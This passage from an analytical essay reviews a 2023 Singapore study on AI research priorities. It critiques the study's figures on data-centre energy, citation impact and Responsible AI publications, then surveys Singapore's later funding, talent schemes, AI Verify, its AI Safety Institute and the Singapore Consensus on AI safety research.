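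Ong and Lim write that a typical 20-megawatt data centre in Singapore uses as much electricity as 60,000 households, and that about 60 data centres used around 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. These figures are hard to reconcile. Sixty such data centres would use as much electricity as 3.6 million households, more than twice as many as Singapore has, and homes account for only a minority of the country's electricity use. Most of the 60 must have been much smaller than the "typical" one or have run well below capacity.

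They also say that data centres produce more than 2% of global carbon emissions, and forecast that this will rise to 3.2% by 2025 and 14% by 2040. The 2025 forecast was almost certainly too high. Power stations produce a little over a third of the world's carbon dioxide, so data centres would have needed about 9% of the world's electricity to cause 3.2% of emissions through their power use. Ong and Lim give a smaller share than that for Singapore, even though it attracts data centres from the whole region. Most estimates for the mid-2020s are around 2% of the world's electricity or less. Counting the emissions from making chips and buildings would raise data centres' share of emissions, but probably not to 3.2%.

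Their concern is still reasonable, because data centres are growing quickly and tend to cluster, so they can strain a small country's electricity supply long before they add much to the global total. Singapore had already paused new data centres in 2019.

Ong and Lim propose four main remedies:

- Researchers can train a model on only the most relevant data. This saves energy fairly directly, as long as they can identify the relevant data cheaply.
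- They can adapt an existing model to a new task instead of training another from scratch.
- Edge computing runs AI on or near the device that collects the data, with less need for a distant data centre.
- Neuromorphic computing uses hardware that imitates the brain, which runs on very little energy.

Adapting existing models is the remedy closest to Ong's own research, and it has become normal practice. The commentary doesn't mention its risks, but the 2023 team warns that an adapted model can inherit biases from the original and leak private information from its training data. A hidden flaw in one model may reach every company that adapts it.

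Edge computing works well for narrow jobs. A*STAR's *Sustainable AI* describes a fall-detection system that processes 23 video frames a second on 3 watts. On a standard set of test videos it was 98.7% accurate, compared with 93.3% for an earlier neural network less suited to small devices. A general-purpose language model is far too large for a device like this. Neuromorphic computing is the most speculative of the four, and developers still train and run the leading models on more conventional chips.

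Ong and Lim also argue in their commentary that AI can help the environment. It could balance supply and demand on power grids as wind and solar output changes with the weather. A*STAR also worked with Archisen, a company with an indoor farm in Singapore, on a model that identified which growing conditions most affected its crops. Ong and Lim say this allowed Archisen to produce up to 100 tonnes of vegetables a year. They do not say how much it grew before or how much electricity the farm uses, so the example does not show a benefit to the climate. They therefore offer little numerical support for their hope that AI as a whole could come close to carbon neutrality.

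### Large computers now, efficient methods later

The 2023 report repeats the AlphaGo Zero figure and adds others. It says leading models grew 300,000-fold in size between about 2012 and 2018, which is probably a mistake, since that figure usually describes the computation used for training. The team also says that configuring and training a large model can emit more than 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, nearly five times what an average car emits in its lifetime. That estimate is for a search through many network designs that used an unusually large amount of computation, and researchers at Google later argued that it was far too high. The search used an evolutionary algorithm, so methods like Ong's can increase AI's computing demands as well as reduce them.

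Despite these warnings, the team's first recommendation on computing is that Singapore consider "investing big" in world-class computers in the short term, to attract and keep researchers who work on large models. In the long term, it recommends basic research on methods that need much less computation. The team partly reconciles the two by proposing a shared national system, so that each institution wouldn't have to run its own.

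The short-term advice has held up well. In 2023 the team complained that large language models became illogical after a few paragraphs and could not keep a story consistent. By late 2026 the leading models had largely overcome these weaknesses, and the companies that built them had enormous computing budgets. Better training methods explain some of the improvement, but a country without large computers would have found it hard to take part in this research.

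Efficiency has also improved a great deal. Much smaller models can now do many things that only the largest could when the team was writing. One common method is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. A*STAR lists it among CFAR's research areas. But someone has to train the large model first, so many of the efficiency gains have depended on scale. The team's division into a short term and a long term is therefore misleading, and funding both at once makes more sense.

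Evolutionary multitasking has played little part in training the leading models. In ordinary training, a program calculates how to adjust billions of parameters at once. An evolutionary algorithm uses only a score for each candidate, which provides much less information for the same effort. Ong's methods are more useful where no such calculation is possible, as in the moulding example, or for choosing a network's design before training starts. The team also suggests using one large model to evolve a family of compact models together, each for a different use. This is a sensible extension of multitasking, but it is only a proposal, and the team reports no measured savings.

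The team hopes that low-computation models will also be "safe, resilient and rationalizable". Smaller models take less computing power to test, which helps, but a compressed neural network can be as opaque and as easy to fool as the original.

Efficient methods may not reduce AI's total energy use either. If an answer takes a tenth of the energy but people ask for twenty times as many answers, total energy use doubles. The team's definition of Sustainable AI allows for this, since it is mainly about whether AI can keep advancing with limited resources. Ong and Lim's goal of near carbon neutrality would also require cleaner electricity or limits on how much people use AI.

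## Research funding, talent and Singapore's international role

Ong's team believed that Singapore was already strong enough in AI research to lead the world in parts of the field. Its main evidence is a measure called field-weighted citation impact. This is the number of citations that a country's papers received, divided by the number that average papers in the same field would have received, so a score of 1 is the world average. The National Research Foundation's 2023 report gives these figures for AI papers from 2018 to 2021:

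| | Field-weighted citation impact | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3.51 | 3,767 | 78,851 |
| Hong Kong | 3.39 | 3,375 | 69,287 |
| Switzerland | 3.12 | 2,915 | 53,777 |
| United States | 2.89 | 50,816 | 818,841 |
| China | 1.84 | 85,996 | 892,675 |

Singapore came first, but its output was small. The United States published more than 13 times as many papers and received over 10 times as many citations. China published 23 times as many papers as Singapore but scored about half as high.

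An average can also hide large differences between papers' scores. If 99 papers score 1 and one famous paper scores 252, the average is 3.51.

The measure probably also favours small places whose researchers often work with people abroad. SciVal, the database the team used, normally counts a joint paper in full for every country involved, so a paper with one author in Singapore and five in California counts as much for Singapore as for the United States. The top three, Singapore, Hong Kong and Switzerland, are all such places. The figures are good evidence that researchers in Singapore take part in influential work, but weaker evidence that the country could do such work by itself.

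Six of the 20 young researchers whom IEEE, an engineering association, honoured in 2018 and 2020 were based in Singapore. The team describes them as "30% of all the top AI researchers in the world", but two short lists of promising young scientists cannot support that claim.

### The count of Responsible AI papers

The team was less satisfied with Singapore's research on Responsible AI. It found 103 articles from Singapore since 2018, but Responsible AI was the main topic of only 9. In most of the others, AI was just a tool. Of the 150 articles it found worldwide, 70 were mainly about Responsible AI.

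It then wrongly states that 47% of all AI articles worldwide were related to Responsible AI, compared with 9% in Singapore. These percentages come from 70 out of 150 articles and 9 out of 103, so they are shares of the articles that the team collected, which were a tiny part of all AI research. The United States alone published over 50,000 AI papers in four years.

The two collections do not look comparable either. Singapore accounted for less than 2% of the AI papers from the 15 countries in the team's citation table, yet its 103 articles would be more than two-thirds of the 150 worldwide. The team probably searched more broadly for Singapore, which would pick up more articles that only touch on the subject and so lower Singapore's percentage.

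Taken at face value, the counts could support the opposite conclusion, since Singapore's 9 articles would be 13% of the world's 70, far more than its share of AI papers in general. A funding agency would be wrong to rely on either figure.

The team admits that publications give an incomplete picture, and says it would be more useful to know whether Singapore rewards research on Responsible AI. As signs that Singapore does, the team names two funded efforts, one on AI for decisions in cities and one on certifying AI systems. The publication count does little to support the team's conclusion that the subject needed more attention, though that conclusion may well be right.

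### The team's advice

Besides a large investment in computers, the team suggested that Singapore consider:

- new institutes or programmes for Sustainable, Responsible and Rationalizable AI, and a research centre on how humans and AI work together
- support for open-source research groups that collaborate across borders
- measures of success that go beyond publications and assess what AI does in the real world
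- doctoral programmes that cross disciplines and universities
- AI as a core undergraduate subject, some teaching about it in primary and secondary schools, and standards for what teachers should know
- a secure, central "data lake", so that researchers in different agencies could use the same data.

The team cites OpenAI as a successful open-source or decentralised group, although OpenAI had kept its largest language models closed since 2020. The data lake fits awkwardly with federated learning, which the team recommends partly because it avoids a central store of data.

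### What Singapore funded

The government has since acted on most of these subjects, though not necessarily because of the team's advice. The clearest evidence of influence is still the 2025 Ethos article in which two officials call the study a key reference for research priorities.

Singapore launched its second National AI Strategy in December 2023. According to the government's *NAIS update*, a May 2026 progress review, the strategy committed to renewing the national plan for AI research. The government also aimed to triple the number of people who build and apply AI systems, to 15,000 over five years.

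The new research plan followed in January 2026, when the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced over S$1 billion for 2025 to 2030 (*Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan*, 2026). The money is for fundamental research, applied research and talent. The funding for fundamental research will pay for research centres in priority areas such as responsible AI, resource-efficient AI, emerging methods and general-purpose AI.

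This is about twice the previous round, which The Star's *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research* (2026) puts at over S$500 million from 2019 to 2023. The new funding is still small by industry standards. Amazon's cloud business alone plans to invest S$23.5 billion in its Singapore operations and infrastructure by 2028. That money is not for research, but it helps show why Singapore cannot compete on scale.

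Two of the plan's priorities, responsible and resource-efficient AI, closely match the team's foundations. The study probably helped, but the government had its own reasons to care about efficiency. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (2026), the digital minister said that Singapore has one of the region's densest concentrations of data centres. It is making room for up to 50% more capacity while trying to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Teo did not mention Yew-Soon Ong or the 2023 study, and the Professor Ong she thanked for guiding students was Luke Ong.

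Teo did not say how much of the money would go to responsible AI. In February 2026, member of Parliament He Ting Ru asked how the government would divide the total among the plan's three areas. MDDI (2026) replied that the funding was meant to sustain long-term investment, create value in high-impact areas and keep Singapore's research competitive.

The team had cited advice on computing from Hyperion, a market research firm, that Singapore consider increasing its largest supercomputer investments by at least 30% to 40% a year for three years, which would make them 2.2 to 2.7 times as large. In June 2026 Singapore launched Aspire 2B, a supercomputer for around 9,000 public researchers. It has the country's largest cluster of advanced Nvidia processors, according to *Singapore launches new AI supercomputer to boost climate, healthcare research* (Koh, 2026). The launch is consistent with the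 advice to invest more, but one new machine does not show that spending grew at the suggested rate.

The team expected AI to change science through "self-driving" laboratories, which run experiments with little human help. The S$120 million AI-for-Science programme includes a laboratory of this kind, where robots will generate data on how to make new materials, according to the National Research Foundation's *NRF announces eight inaugural projects under the AI-for-Science (AI4S) Initiative* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors*, puts the laboratory's cost at S$10 million.

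One of the eight projects directly concerns safety. Imperial College London's Singapore centre and the National University of Singapore are building tools to check software, including AI-written code. In the most rigorous cases, the tools will prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. A*STAR leads two other projects, one on designing mRNA vaccines and one on finding catalysts with methods that need much less computing power. The announcement lists the institutions behind each project but not the researchers, so it is unclear from the announcement whether Ong is involved in any of them.

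### Talent, open models and measures of success

The government's plans for talent go well beyond the doctoral programmes that the team proposed. By May 2026, nine researchers from abroad held visiting professorships that paired them with local academics. The government also wants 100,000 workers to become "bilingual" over three years, meaning skilled both in their own field and in using AI. It plans to encourage interest in AI research before university and to revise what universities and colleges teach.

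Singapore has released two open-source families of language models. AI Singapore's SEA-LION is for Southeast Asian languages, and A*STAR's MERaLiON is for the region's speech, including local accents and dialects. The Indonesian company GoTo built its own model on SEA-LION. Both families fit the team's advice to develop AI for local and regional needs, although they come from national programmes rather than the independent groups the team wanted to encourage.

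The government seems to have moved away from one large data pool. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) emphasises access to the right datasets for particular uses, with protection for privacy and commercial interests. This is slower for researchers, who may have to negotiate for each dataset, but a single breach would expose less data.

Better measures of success are less evident. In her speech, Teo described success as a vibrant and close-knit research community. She cited 40 events that week and more than 4,000 participants in a year at Lorong AI, a shared workspace for people in the field. These numbers measure the community's activity but not whether anyone uses its research.

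The broader research budget may have a larger effect. CNA's *Singapore steps up efforts to turn research into real-world impact* (2026) describes a S$37 billion national research plan that includes a new grant to develop early-stage technologies until private companies can invest in them. The grant should reward useful research, but commercial success is a poor measure of whether an AI system is fair or safe.

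### AI Verify and the AI Safety Institute

The team calls Singapore "a frontrunner in Responsible AI" and a potential world leader in it. The team's own count of publications suggested otherwise, so the claim rests mostly on governance.

In 2019 Singapore introduced its Model AI Governance Framework, which advises organisations on the ethical and governance problems of using AI. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems. The team presents AI Verify as an example of Singapore's expertise in "formal verification", but that term normally means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. AI Verify combines technical tests of a model with checks on how a company manages it, and a model that passes every test can still fail on an untested input.

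The government later set up an AI Safety Institute at NTU's Digital Trust Centre. The institute works on testing, the safe design and use of models, identifying AI-generated content, and governance. Its research includes using language models to attack other language models, so that developers can find weaknesses first. The institute also lists six projects from Singapore's research institutions, two of them at A*STAR. One tests AI for unfairness and repairs it, and the other studies how far people can trust systems that learn by trial and error.

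The institute deals more with current AI than the 2023 report did, since most of its research topics concern language models or other generative AI. But its stated goals mainly concern reliability and harmful content, and do not include preventing loss of control.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has gone further on loss of control as a host of international meetings. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divide the work into three areas:

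1. Risk assessment is about measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes the risk that people lose control of an AI system.
2. Development is about specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and verifying the result.
3. Control is about monitoring a system after its release and intervening when necessary.

Yew-Soon Ong is not on the list of contributors. From NTU, Luke Ong was on the planning committee and Yong Kiam Tan also took part. Kwok Yan Lam represented the AI Safety Institute. Cheston Tan, A*STAR's contributor, had been on Yew-Soon Ong's 2023 team, as had Bryan Low, who contributed from the National University of Singapore.

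The second meeting took place from 17 to 19 May 2026, according to *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, a notice from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. This area covers preparing for failures and responding to them.

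They also published ten principles for managing AI agents. One is "least privilege", or giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. Another is that people must be able to interrupt it. These are much more useful to someone deploying an agent than the 2023 team's 60-40 split between humans and AI.

Yew-Soon Ong is also missing from the 2026 list. Luke Ong was on the steering committee, Lu Wei contributed from NTU, and Tan Yong Khiam is listed under both NTU and A*STAR. Yew-Soon Ong's absence from both lists does not indicate whether he agrees with the priorities, but he cannot be credited with them.

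The meetings may be Singapore's most distinctive contribution to AI safety. Few places can bring together researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with colleagues from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The resulting documents are not binding and do not fund the research they prioritize. Teo mentioned offers of funding at the 2026 meeting without giving an amount.

### Voluntary guidance and possible new rules

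Singapore has laws that apply to some uses of AI, including laws on personal data and on deepfakes of election candidates, but most of its AI-specific guidance is voluntary.

The government kept adding to this guidance in 2026. It launched a model framework for AI agents in January and has since updated it, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Nvidia boosts Singapore's embodied AI capabilities*. In July, the government published guidelines asking chatbot providers to explain their products' limits, safety practices and use of data on a plain-language "info card". Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and several large Singapore companies intend to use the guidelines "as a reference" over the following year. This is a weak commitment, and the companies that most need the guidance are probably not the ones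 most willing to make it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus itself offers some support for this criticism. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

The government argues that trust helps people adopt AI. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), the minister said Singapore cannot outspend the biggest investors in AI, so it aims to be a place where people use the technology responsibly. She denied that safety holds back innovation and said Singapore does not rely on markets alone to solve every problem. One of her examples was a new programme to accredit independent AI testers so that companies know which ones to trust.

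Accrediting testers is a sensible approach for companies that want to test their systems. It does much less about companies that don't want to, because it sets a standard for testers but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Singapore has limited power over the foreign companies that build the leading models, which is a reason to be cautious about strict rules for developers. This is a weaker reason to avoid regulating the banks, hospitals and other organisations that use those models in Singapore.

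In September 2026 Teo said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). By October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*). In November another minister, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that Singapore was working on safeguards and standards for AI agents (AsiaOne, 2026, *Who answers for AI agents?*).

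Teo's comparison with aviation, if meant literally, would imply a large change, because airlines must use certified aircraft and licensed pilots. The 2023 team lists the model framework and AI Verify among Singapore's achievements but does not discuss whether such measures should be compulsory, and Ong does not appear to have taken a public position on this.
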